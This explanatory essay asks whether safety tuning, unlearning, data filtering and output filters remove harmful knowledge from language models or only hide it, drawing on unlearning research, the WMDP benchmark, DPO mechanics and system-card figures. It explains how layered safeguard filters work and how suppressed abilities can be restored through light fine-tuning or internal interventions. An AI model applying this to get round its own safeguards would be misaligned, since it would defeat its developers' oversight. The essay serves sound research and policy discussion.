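# Does suppressing an AI model's outputs remove harmful knowledge or only conceal it? Safety tuning, unlearning and access to raw model behaviour

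## How a language model learns, and where its answers can be blocked

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Each model learns from an enormous collection of documents, some of which cover subjects its developer doesn't want it to help with, such as handling dangerous viruses or breaking computer security. To block such answers, developers screen what the model writes, train it to decline, try to erase what it has learned, or leave the documents out of its training. These methods can look the same to a user, who gets no useful answer either way, but they have quite different effects on the model, and it is often unclear whether the blocked knowledge is gone or only hidden.

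A harmless fact makes the methods easier to compare. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses the question of whether the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. General knowledge about the WHO can rule out dates centuries earlier, but it is almost no help in choosing between two neighbouring years, which requires the fact itself.

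### From documents to an assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, normally the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. Suppose the passage is "The World Health Organization dates from 1948" and the year is a single token. If the model gave 1948 a probability of 10%, the penalty is about 2.3. At 90% it falls to about 0.1.

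After each batch of passages, the program shifts the model's weights slightly in whichever direction lowers the penalty. A model consists of layers of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. The small models that researchers often study have hundreds of millions or several billion weights. The weights come to encode the WHO's founding year, without anyone entering it, because it makes documents about the WHO easier to predict.

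The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the order in which developers carry out these steps. They first collect and clean the documents, removing duplicates and sometimes material that contains dangerous knowledge. They then train the model to predict the next token, a stage called pretraining that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has a broad store of information but no particular tendency to answer questions. Given the WHO question, a base model may well write "1948", but it may also write another quiz question, since in many documents one quiz question follows another.

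Developers next fine-tune the base model, which means training it further in shorter rounds. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good responses, and a further round often rewards the responses that human raters prefer. The model is now an assistant and answers the WHO question simply with "1948". Safety tuning uses the same techniques with examples that pair harmful requests with refusals or softened answers. A developer who wanted to keep founding years secret could add questions about them, each paired with a polite refusal. In practice, developers go back and forth between these steps.

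In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to stored facts during tuning by comparing several small models before and after it. They gave a model a true statement, such as one that correctly names the country a city is in, and then a false one. They then copied the model's internal activity from the first run into the second, one place at a time. If the copy moved the model's verdict from "false" towards "true", that place evidently helped to carry the fact. For Llama 3.1, a widely used model with eight billion weights, the maps of these places before and after full tuning correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. However, the internal pattern associated with refusing differed between the base and tuned models.

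Tuning did add something to the model's handling of facts too, since activity copied from the base model worked in the tuned one, while copying in the other direction often failed. The experiment used simple facts that nobody had tried to suppress, so it cannot show what happens to dangerous knowledge. The results fit the common view that a model learns most of its facts in pretraining and that tuning mostly determines how it uses them.

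The last step is to build a product around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. This software may include an output filter, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them.

### Four places to stop the answer

Suppose, then, that a developer wants nobody to learn the WHO's founding year from its assistant. It can step in at four points.

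| Point | Method | What the developer does about 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | Data filtering | Takes out the passages that give the year, before pretraining starts |
| The trained weights | Unlearning | Alters the finished model so that it no longer produces the year |
| The trained tendency to answer | Safety tuning | Trains the model to decline questions about founding years |
| The surroundings of the model | Output filter | Runs a second program that spots the year in a reply and withholds the reply |

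Unlearning and safety tuning both change the model's weights, and the distinction between them is less clear than the table suggests. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge, while safety tuning is meant to change behaviour. Developers also combine methods. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a company statement of November 2026, treats model tuning, blocking safeguards and monitoring as layers of a single defence.

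*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removal from suppression, and the distinction applies across all four points. Removal takes information out of the model's weights. Suppression makes the model, or the product around it, less likely to express the information, whether or not the weights still hold it. An output filter is pure suppression, because it leaves the model unchanged. The filter also needs the information it blocks. The paper's example is a program that must be able to recognise Spiderman to catch pictures of him. In the same way, a filter against "1948" has to contain 1948, so the product as a whole still holds the fact.

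Data filtering is in one sense the cleanest form of removal, because a passage left out of the training data cannot shape the model's weights. But the developer has to decide which passages to leave out. A developer might delete every sentence that gives the WHO's founding year but overlook a news item about its 75th anniversary in 2023, from which the year can be calculated. Bogen and colleagues describe the general difficulty of deleting enough that the model cannot work out the rest, without also removing a good deal that nobody meant to lose.

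### Why nobody can delete the fact like a row in a database

In a database, the WHO's founding year sits in one field of one row, and a single command can delete it without changing the row for UNICEF. A model has no such field. Each training passage slightly changes a great many weights, and countless passages change each weight, so the weights that make "1948" more likely after a mention of the WHO also affect what the model writes about other dates and organisations, and even its ordinary grammar. According to Bogen and colleagues, people cannot read the weights, so they cannot pick out and remove the ones that hold a given piece of information.

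The maps that Du and colleagues drew show only coarsely where facts are, so they don't contradict this. Each map is an average over a set of up to several hundred pairs of statements, and marks the layers and the words of the sentence at which copied activity makes a difference. Many facts share those places, so the maps don't give the location of any single fact.

The sure way to remove a document's influence is to train a new model from scratch without it. Researchers often call this the "gold standard" of unlearning, but it discards all the earlier training and is often prohibitively expensive for the largest models. It also removes only information that someone can identify in specific documents. A developer can exclude one virology paper but cannot do the same for the idea of how to make a toxic molecule, which a model pieces together from thousands of chemistry texts. Most of the cheaper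 unlearning methods for language models start from the finished weights, and Bogen and colleagues judge that they amount to suppression.

### Three things that people call the raw model

If a model's answers don't reliably show what its weights contain, an obvious remedy is to examine the model without its safeguards. People call this the "raw" model, but they use the word for three different things.

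A "raw model" can mean the base model, as it comes out of pretraining. It can also mean a helpful-only model, which the developer has tuned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, and keeps mainly for testing. The term is also used for the released model with its output filters switched off.

If the developer with the secret date has both trained its assistant to decline and put a filter around it, the assistant will most likely still decline with the filter off, because the refusal comes from its own weights. The helpful-only model answers "1948". The base model might give the year, continue with another question, or produce an encyclopaedia-style paragraph. Three people could therefore each test a different version, call it "the raw model", and truthfully disagree about whether it reveals the year. But if the developer had kept every trace of the year out of the training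 data, all three versions would have to guess, because none of them restores the missing data.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how easily different meanings of "no safeguards" can be confused. The two products have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is open to the general public and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these in Mythos 5.1 for people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic writes in one passage that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards". Yet in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models did, so the phrase can hardly mean that the model lacks safety tuning. A separate helpful-only version does lack it, and the same document describes that version as being without "any safeguards".

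The choice of model version affects what a test can reveal. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself, the helpful-only version fell well short of the necessary skill, while the fully trained model refused. The refusal alone would not have shown whether the model was unable or unwilling. On cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most measures without safeguards, and about equal to it with them.

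### Open and closed weights

Who can examine any of these versions depends on who has the weights. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such releases are not fully open source, because they come without the training documents and training software. A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

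This makes a large difference to the four points of intervention. The developer of a closed model can keep a filter running, watch for abuse and correct mistakes later. Once the weights are public, whoever runs a copy decides whether to use a filter and can train away the safety tuning. This can even happen by accident, since Tse and colleagues cite findings that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They add that running and altering the largest open models still takes considerable computing power and expertise, so the danger from frontier models comes mostly from people with resources. Even so, an open-weight developer has to rely on the protection that remains in the weights, so the difference between removal and suppression matters most for them.

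### A harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Measuring that difference is awkward, because a public test of whether a model knows how to make a weapon would itself help people make one. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, avoided this with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge, leads up to it or forms a component of it. Specialists wrote them, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, but later studies use a smaller set. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, lists 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

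Every question has four possible answers, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. On the biology part, a guesser would score between roughly 22.6% and 27.4% about 95% of the time. Researchers typically test a model before and after applying a method meant to remove the knowledge, to see how close the score falls to 25%. They usually also run MMLU, a general test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, to check that the method has not damaged the model's other abilities.

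A model can score well above the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing any biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They therefore also used a stricter set of 868 questions, which left out those that three other models could guess from the answer choices alone.

Low scores are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need. That is reasonable if the model has not been through unlearning or safety tuning. After either one, a score of 25% is just as consistent with a model that still has the information but no longer picks the right answer as with one that has lost the information.

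A researcher can't tell these apart from the model's answers alone, and may need to retrain the model a little, examine its internal activity, or compare it with the helpful-only version. With a closed model, only the developer can do any of this or allow someone else to. This raises the technical question of what each kind of blocking leaves in the model, and the political question of who should be able to see it.

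## What it means for a model to know something or not to know it

Whether suppression removes knowledge depends partly on what counts as knowledge. We might say a model knows a fact if it states it, if it could state it, if its weights contain it, or if restoring the fact takes less work than teaching it from scratch. These standards often lead to the same conclusion, but not when someone has altered the model to suppress certain outputs.

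Four versions of one model show where. Each faces the question of whether the WHO dates from 1948 or 1949.

- The *refusing model* learned the year in pretraining, and its developer then trained it to decline.
- The *unlearned model* also learned the year, but its developer then altered the weights until it did no better than chance on such questions.
- The *untaught model* went through pretraining on documents with no trace of the year.
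- The *untaught model with search* has the same weights as the untaught model but can look things up on the web.

### What the model says

The simplest standard is that a model knows a fact if and only if it states it. By this standard, only the untaught model with search knows the year. The standard matches what users experience, and anyone can apply it without seeing the weights. But it treats the refusing model and the untaught model as the same, when the problem is to find out whether they differ.

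It also works poorly for rare answers. The software around a model usually picks each token partly at random, according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different replies. Suppose that the refusing model declines 99 times in 100 and gives 1948 once. In 100 independent tries, the probability that the year appears at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A researcher who asks ten times has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, while one who asks a thousand times almost certainly will, so they could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

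A single correct answer doesn't show that a model knows a fact. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random from its vocabulary. Given enough tries, it will produce the founding year of any organisation, but it knows nothing about them. If the correct year is 1948, a model that spread its guesses evenly over the twentieth century would also give it 1% of the time. To tell a guess from a leak, a researcher has to compare how often the model gives 1948 with how often it gives nearby years. If 1948 turns up in 1% of replies and 1949 in 0.01%, the model very probably has the fact. If both turn up in 1%, it may well be guessing, and a user who collects the replies learns nothing from them.

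Harding and Sharadin conclude that the more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability. They add that the threshold for reliability depends on the purpose, since for something like hate speech even a single instance may be too many.

Correct answers can mislead too. If a user tells a model to reply "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct reply is not evidence that the model can add.

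### What the model could say if it tried

Harding and Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". More precisely, there must be some set of background conditions in which, across a range of questions, the model succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. Here "the model" means the weights and architecture, while the background conditions include the wording of the request, the method of picking tokens, and any filters or tools around the model.

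Harding and Sharadin suggest a test for whether a model is "trying" to do something, a word that here implies no will or intention. The output should change when the part of the question that matters changes, and stay the same when only other parts change. If a model is trying to give founding years, replacing the WHO with UNICEF should change its answer, while rewording the question should not. A stock refusal fails the first condition because it reads the same for either organisation, so it is better explained as declining than as answering. A trained refusal therefore counts as not trying, and the proposed procedure discards it instead of marking it wrong.

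On this account, the refusing model still has the ability. Harding and Sharadin think that safety tuning mostly changes how often a model tries, and doesn't change how likely it is to succeed when it does. They think this partly because tuning adjusts the weights very little compared with pretraining, and partly because the usual tuning algorithms penalise large departures from the model's original outputs.

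The unlearned model is harder to classify. If it consistently gives the same wrong year for each organisation, it is trying and failing, so it lacks the ability, at least in those conditions. If it produces noise, it isn't trying, and nobody can tell whether it has the ability until someone finds conditions in which it tries.

Search tools cause a different problem. The definition requires only that some suitable conditions exist, so the untaught model would seem to have the ability because somebody could connect it to the web. It is reasonable to say that this model can answer, but odd to say that it knows the answer. A doctored web page would show the difference, because a model that relies on a page giving 1949 will also give 1949. Harding and Sharadin offer two ways to be more precise. An evaluator can treat a permanently attached tool as part of the model, or ask only what the model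 can do in one particular product, with that product's tools and filters held fixed.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a weak point in their account. Safety tuning could be so effective that the model never tries, whatever the conditions. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, even though it seems natural to say that the tuning has removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin aren't sure that this conditional claim is definitely true or false, given how thin their notion of trying is. They mention a possible repair from the philosophy of human action, which requires that some step leading to success be practically available. For a language model, they suggest measuring availability by the probability that the model takes that step. But this makes ability a matter of degree, so it is again hard to classify a model with a 1% chance of giving an answer.

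The account also fits skills better than single facts, because applying it requires a range of questions and some harmless variations on each. An evaluator would have to test a model on the founding years of many organisations, and could say little about whether it knows the WHO's in particular.

### The packed glass

Philosophers face a similar puzzle about dispositions, which are properties such as fragility that concern what an object would do. By a simple definition, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a counterexample due to the philosophers Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird, in which a fragile glass is protected with packing material. It would no longer break when struck, but it seems just as fragile as before. Johnston calls the packing a masker, and Bird calls it an antidote, by analogy with a remedy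 that keeps a swallowed poison from doing harm. A masked disposition is still present, so the packed glass differs from a plastic cup, which isn't fragile at all.

Harding and Sharadin call a model behind a perfect output filter "masked" because it keeps its general ability but cannot exercise it in that product. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, distinguishes a glass from the parcel made up of the glass and its wrapping. The parcel isn't disposed to break when dropped, although the glass inside is. Similarly, it can be true both that a chatbot will never reveal the WHO's founding year and that the model inside it would.

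Turyn argues that a mask need not work every time. Bubble wrap that cuts a glass's chance of breaking from 100% to 10% is still a mask, even when the glass breaks. Other dispositions are weak without any mask. A fair coin lands heads only half the time, though nothing masks its disposition to land heads. The model that gives 1948 in one reply out of a hundred might have a strong tendency to give that year, which a mask reduces to 1%, or merely a weak tendency to guess it. The frequency is the same either way, so a researcher would have to see what happens without any mask.

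According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reject the usual view that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They hold that it is disposed only to break when struck without its packing. A developer could likewise claim that its model has no disposition to reveal the year, only a disposition to reveal it when the safeguards are off. Turyn objects that endlessly many things could interfere with a disposition, so nobody could finish the list of exceptions. The developer would have the same problem listing every condition under which its claim holds.

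Refusal training fits the analogy less well than a filter does. Packing is a separate, removable object, but a trained refusal is in the same weights as the fact and is present in every conversation. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird argue that when people who follow a rule sometimes go wrong, their contrary dispositions cannot simply be masking a disposition to follow the rule, because at least some of these are lasting and internal to the person. If the same holds for models, the refusing model is disposed only to decline and has no hidden disposition to say 1948.

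Other philosophers accept internal masks. Turyn's example is drunkenness, an internal state that interferes with some of the drinker's capacities. Unlike drunkenness, which wears off by itself, refusal training lasts until someone changes the weights. "Masked" seems a fair description of the refusing model if a small change can remove the refusal and leave everything else as it was. Experiments are needed to determine whether that is possible, and whether unlearning has hidden a fact or destroyed it.

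### What the weights hold

Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of a model's weights. Suppose the WHO had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and every document gave that date. A developer trains a model on those documents and then applies an unlearning method to the founding date. If the method really removes the fact, the final weights should not differ predictably from those of a model that went through the same process in the actual world, though they may differ by chance because training involves randomness.

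In symbols, Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights after training, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I stands for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another, here in bits. If it is zero, even someone who could read the weights perfectly would do no better than toss a coin between 1948 and 1949.

A worked example shows how a model's answers can rule this out. If both years are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty about Y is exactly one bit. Suppose that the model picks the right year 90% of the time, and is as likely to mistake 1948 for 1949 as the reverse. Once someone has heard its answer, the remaining uncertainty is

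−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

The answer therefore supplies about 1 − 0.469 = 0.53 bits. The model produces the answer from its weights and some random choices, and random choices cannot add information about the WHO, so the weights must hold at least 0.53 bits. By the same calculation, an accuracy of 75% implies at least 0.19 bits, and 99% implies at least 0.92.

These figures are minimums. At 50% accuracy the minimum is zero, but the weights may still hold the whole bit, as they do in a model that always refuses. Very low scores can also indicate knowledge. A model that always chose the wrong year would score 0% and still hold a full bit, because anyone who noticed could reverse its answers. If a developer trained a model until it gave 1948 a far lower probability than any neighbouring year, that low probability would also point to the answer.

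The 90% in this example describes how well the answer follows the truth across the possible cases, not how often one model repeats itself. A model that replied "1948" to every question about dates would be right about the WHO each time, but its answer would carry no information because it would be the same if the truth were 1949. Researchers can test a model only in the actual world, so they ask about many separate facts of the same kind and average the results.

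The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess, such as whether the year was 1948 or 1949. It also fits skills badly. Deeb and Roger note that an ability such as coding is hard to divide into facts that can't be inferred from one another.

By this standard, the refusing model knows the year and the untaught model doesn't. Giving the untaught model search lets the system find the answer but doesn't change the model's weights. The unlearned model could hold anywhere from zero to one bit of that information, and its chance-level score doesn't show how much. Deeb and Roger tested several unlearning methods on facts from pretraining and found that most of the information was still there.

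### What it costs to bring the fact back

The information standard is strict, since removal is incomplete if even a hundredth of a bit remains. A more practical approach is to divide the effort needed to recover the knowledge by the effort needed to teach it to a model that never had it. The closer this ratio is to one, the more completely the knowledge has been removed.

As an invented example, suppose a developer suppresses a model's knowledge of virology and 20 steps of fine-tuning restore it. If a similar model that was never trained on virology needs 1,000 steps to reach the same score, the ratio of the two is 0.02, and most of the knowledge was probably only hidden. A ratio near 1 would suggest that little or nothing useful remained.

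Harding and Sharadin support part of this idea. Strictly speaking, they regard a fine-tuned model as a new model, because fine-tuning differs from other training only in degree. But they think that if a model succeeds after very little fine-tuning, the original model probably had the ability already. They suggest that the computing power required could measure how hard an ability is to bring out.

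Deeb and Roger point out that the number of steps means little without a reliable baseline. An untaught twin would provide one, but it would have to be trained from scratch. They also mention methods that deliberately make a model slow to fine-tune. Such a model could have a ratio above 1 with all its knowledge intact, so a high step count shows that the knowledge is hard to reach but does not prove that it is gone.

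The ratio is also not much use for a single fact. One sentence is enough to teach any model when the WHO began, so teaching and recovery both take almost no effort. A more revealing test is to fine-tune the model on the founding years of other organisations and then ask about the WHO. A model that never learned the year cannot recover it this way, however long the training lasts, because the other dates don't contain it. A model whose knowledge of founding years was only suppressed may start to give them again. Deeb and Roger based their experiment on this idea.

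It also matters whose effort is counted. Search lets a user who just wants the year find it with almost no effort, but it doesn't change the effort needed to fine-tune the untaught model.

Applied to the four models, the standards give these answers:

| Does it know the year? | Refusing model | Unlearned model | Untaught model | Untaught model with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | No, apart from rare answers | No | No | Yes |
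| Ability | Yes, because a refusal is not an attempt | No if it tries and fails, otherwise unclear | No, unless possible tools count | Yes, by using the tool |
| Information | Yes | Depends on what remains in the weights | No | Not in its weights |
| Cost | Yes, if the refusal is cheap to undo | To the degree that recovery is cheaper than teaching | No | No for fine-tuning, but the user can get it almost free |

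### Why neither removal nor suppression guarantees the other

Bogen and colleagues argue that a model's answers can include a fact that is missing from its weights, and can omit a fact that the weights still contain.

The second is easier to refute, because an unusual request may bring out information that suppression has left in the weights. If a law required a company to remove someone's data from a model, blocking answers that reveal the data would probably not be enough.

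The first assumption fails because models generalise. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer deletes every document that contains a particular phone number, but the model will still have learned what phone numbers look like and may produce that one anyway. They also describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse but included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World, and the model can still produce a recognisable Mickey.

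Users can also supply knowledge that the developer has removed. Bogen and colleagues cite work on "ununlearning", in which a request reintroduces the missing knowledge and the model reasons with it as if it had never been removed. In another of their examples, a developer retrains a model without one person's records. A user then enters that person's address and other details, and the model infers their health from what it learned about similar people. A search tool can also return missing facts, without the user having to know them.

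The word "removal" is also ambiguous. Bogen and colleagues are mainly concerned with removing the influence of particular training documents, while Deeb and Roger are concerned with removing the answer to a question. If the articles that state the year are deleted but the story about the WHO's 75th anniversary stays in the training data, the answer remains. Conversely, weights that reveal nothing about the year could still carry traces of a deleted article's style or of other facts in it.

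### Which account suits which purpose

The risk of misuse depends on how much help someone can get from a model and how hard they have to work for it. Assessing a closed model therefore means testing the whole product, including its search tools, and measuring how often a persistent user gets an answer the model rarely gives. With an open-weight model, the effort needed to recover knowledge matters more, because users can fine-tune the model. Deeb and Roger concede that safety doesn't strictly require complete removal, since it could be enough to make information very hard to reach. They still think removal is likely to give better assurance, because it is difficult to test how well hidden information will stay hidden, and researchers have tended to overestimate how well it does.

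Even perfect removal of harmful knowledge would not determine how dangerous a model is. Bogen and colleagues observe that the danger also depends on the user, who may already have a recipe and lack only one detail that is harmless by itself.

Whether suppression is enough to protect privacy depends on what the person objects to. Someone who never agreed to a company's use of their records may want them removed from the training data, but may not mind guesses a model makes from other people's records. Someone who wants to hide the information from strangers may be satisfied with suppression. Bogen and colleagues compare suppression with a 2019 ruling of the European Union's Court of Justice, which required Google to keep certain results out of its European search listings but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. However, a filter would itself have to contain the private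 details. None of the four accounts covers false statements. A model that wrongly describes a person as ill doesn't know anything about their health, but it may still violate their privacy.

The information standard comes closest to what people ordinarily mean when they say that a model doesn't know a fact, but it is the hardest to establish. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test cannot guarantee that information is gone, because an unlearning method might hide each fact separately, in a different part of the model. A developer can more safely say that its model declines to answer, that a stated amount of fine-tuning failed to restore the knowledge, or that certain documents were excluded from training. Deeb and Roger recommend that researchers who propose unlearning methods state whether they mean to remove information or to make it harder to access.

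## Output filters and refusal training

An output filter is usually a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories, such as ordinary programming help and help with a break-in. It runs alongside the language model and scores requests, replies or both. When the score for a forbidden category passes a threshold, the system withholds the reply. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful replies but also more harmless ones.

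### What the filters check

Large developers now filter in stages. Anthropic screens all traffic to Claude Fable 5.1 with a probe, a simple detector that works on the model's internal activity rather than its text. If the probe flags an exchange as related to cybersecurity, a separate language model examines it, and the system blocks or allows the exchange based on both results.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its newest model. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A second model then compares each reply with a list of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. For some riskier uses, OpenAI also monitors Astra's internal activity as it writes. If the system detects a pattern that tends to precede harmful content, it pauses sending the reply until another check clears it or confirms the block.

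These filters don't alter the model's weights. They have their own weights, and even a detector attached to the model's internal activity only measures that activity. Such a detector works only if the model contains something to detect. OpenAI trains a new one for each model because the internal patterns differ, and the pattern for a subject would presumably be weaker or missing in a model that held no information about it.

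Which requests the filters block is a matter of policy. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for security flaws in source code, which people write and read, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which computers run, because attackers often have no access to the source. This boundary depends on who is likely to be asking, so it is weak evidence of what the model can do. Anthropic also expects the filters to stop some harmless work, since it chose a wide safety margin.

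### One model, several products

Anthropic first sold one model under two levels of protection in June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 routed certain risky requests to the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which followed in September, work similarly.

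The filters caught Anthropic's cybersecurity tests so consistently that the company treats Fable 5.1 as nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on such tasks and publishes no separate scores for it. Fable 5.1's replies on these tasks therefore mostly reflect Opus 4.8's security skills. With the filters off, the same weights that Fable 5.1 uses produced a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) in 245 of 250 attempts on an older version of Firefox's code.

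OpenAI offers Astra with at least three levels of safeguards. Ordinary users get the full set, and accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk get a stricter version. Approved security workers can apply for a looser one called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported two days before the launch that only a small group of testers, including the US government, would at first have full access to Astra's cybersecurity abilities.

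When asked to write demonstration exploits, which security workers use to check whether a flaw is serious, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. On simulated attacks like those organisations commission to test their own defences, its score rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

Even Daybreak Blue doesn't show everything a model can do, because it removes the filters but leaves trained refusals in place. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that help separate the effects of the two. When OpenAI asked for help with advanced attack techniques, Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its filters on and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI had trained further, completed 95.0%.

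That further training aimed both to reduce refusals and to improve certain security skills, so the jump from 2% to 95% doesn't measure refusals alone. But Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on the standard version of ExploitBench, a difficult test of building exploits for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, so most of the gap probably came from refusals. A researcher who switched off only the filters would therefore have learned almost nothing about what Sol could do with these requests.

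### How refusal training changes the odds

Developers train refusals by showing a model which answers to prefer. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a popular method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training example consists of a request, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The training program compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before tuning, and calculates this penalty:

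loss = −log σ(β log P − β log N)

P is the probability the model now gives the preferred answer, divided by the probability the frozen copy gives it. N is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the penalty responds to changes in the two ratios. If β is 1, the formula simplifies to log(1 + N/P), so the penalty shrinks as P rises relative to N.

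For the developer who wants to hide the WHO's founding year, the preferred answer is a polite refusal and the rejected answer is "1948". The untuned model might refuse with a probability of 10% and answer "1948" with a probability of 80%. Before tuning, P and N are both 1, and the penalty is log 2, or about 0.69. If tuning raises the probability of the refusal to 90% and cuts that of "1948" to 1%, P becomes 9, N becomes 0.0125, and the penalty drops to about 0.001.

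The formula includes only the probabilities of answers, so the method doesn't favour removal over suppression. A model that had lost the year could score as well as one that had merely stopped giving it. Training also adjusts the weights gradually from where pretraining left them, so it tends to settle on a nearby solution. Starting a reply differently probably takes a smaller adjustment than erasing a fact, but researchers had to look inside tuned models to find out.

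### What researchers found inside tuned models

Lee and colleagues studied this in GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers, using toxic language in place of dangerous knowledge. They first trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments to tell toxic from non-toxic text. They then searched the model for units whose effect most resembled the pattern the probe had found. Each unit adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's running calculation, scaled by how active the unit is, which makes some words more likely. Some of the units they found promoted insults and obscenities. To confirm that these units mattered, the team subtracted one unit's contribution while the model generated text, and the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

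The team then prepared 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations for DPO, although training levelled off after about 6,000 pairs. DPO cut the model's toxicity score to 0.208, less than half the original, and hardly changed its general writing quality.

The units that promoted toxic words were still in the tuned model. Each set of weights was almost identical to the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means that the two sets point in exactly the same direction. Lee and colleagues found that many tiny changes across the layers together shifted the model's internal activity, which made the toxic units less active. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it, and showed that a simple intervention could bring the toxic behaviour back.

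In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had already found something similar for fine-tuning in general. They used artificial tasks so they knew exactly what a model had learned. In one experiment, a small model learned to count letters in strings, and 99.9% of its training was with the letter *a*. The team then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings in which *b* always appeared exactly once more than *a*. The evidence suggests that the model mostly kept counting *a* and added one, rather than learning to count *b* itself.

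Jain and colleagues call this added step a "wrapper", because it covers an existing ability and makes it seem to have changed. When they deleted just 5 to 15 of the model's units, its accuracy recovered for counting *a* and fell for counting *b*. A probe could also still read the number of *a*s from the model's internal activity.

They then tested how quickly further training restored the old skill. In this experiment it took about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model that had trained on *b* needed about 4,500 steps, and larger adjustments at each step, to learn to count *a*. This advantage was moderate, but it was much greater when pretraining had included plenty of practice with *b*. Restoring the skill then took only 100 to 1,000 steps.

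A further experiment is closer to the question of removal. The team trained small models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. Afterwards they retrained the models to include twists again, and compared them with a model whose pretraining had contained no stories with twists. For the fine-tuning recipe that suppressed twists best, the share of stories with a twist rose as follows:

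| Steps of retraining | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then tuned to avoid them | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Before retraining, the two models' stories looked equally free of twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the model that had previously learned to write twists included them far more often, which suggests that the skill had survived. The other fine-tuning recipes are less useful for comparison because they left twists in 31% to 69% of stories before retraining. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from only a small number of stories, and the smaller differences probably mean little.

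Fine-tuning did not always leave the old ability intact. When Jain and colleagues made larger adjustments at each training step, internal traces of that ability weakened in some conditions. They concluded that fine-tuning "rarely" alters underlying abilities.

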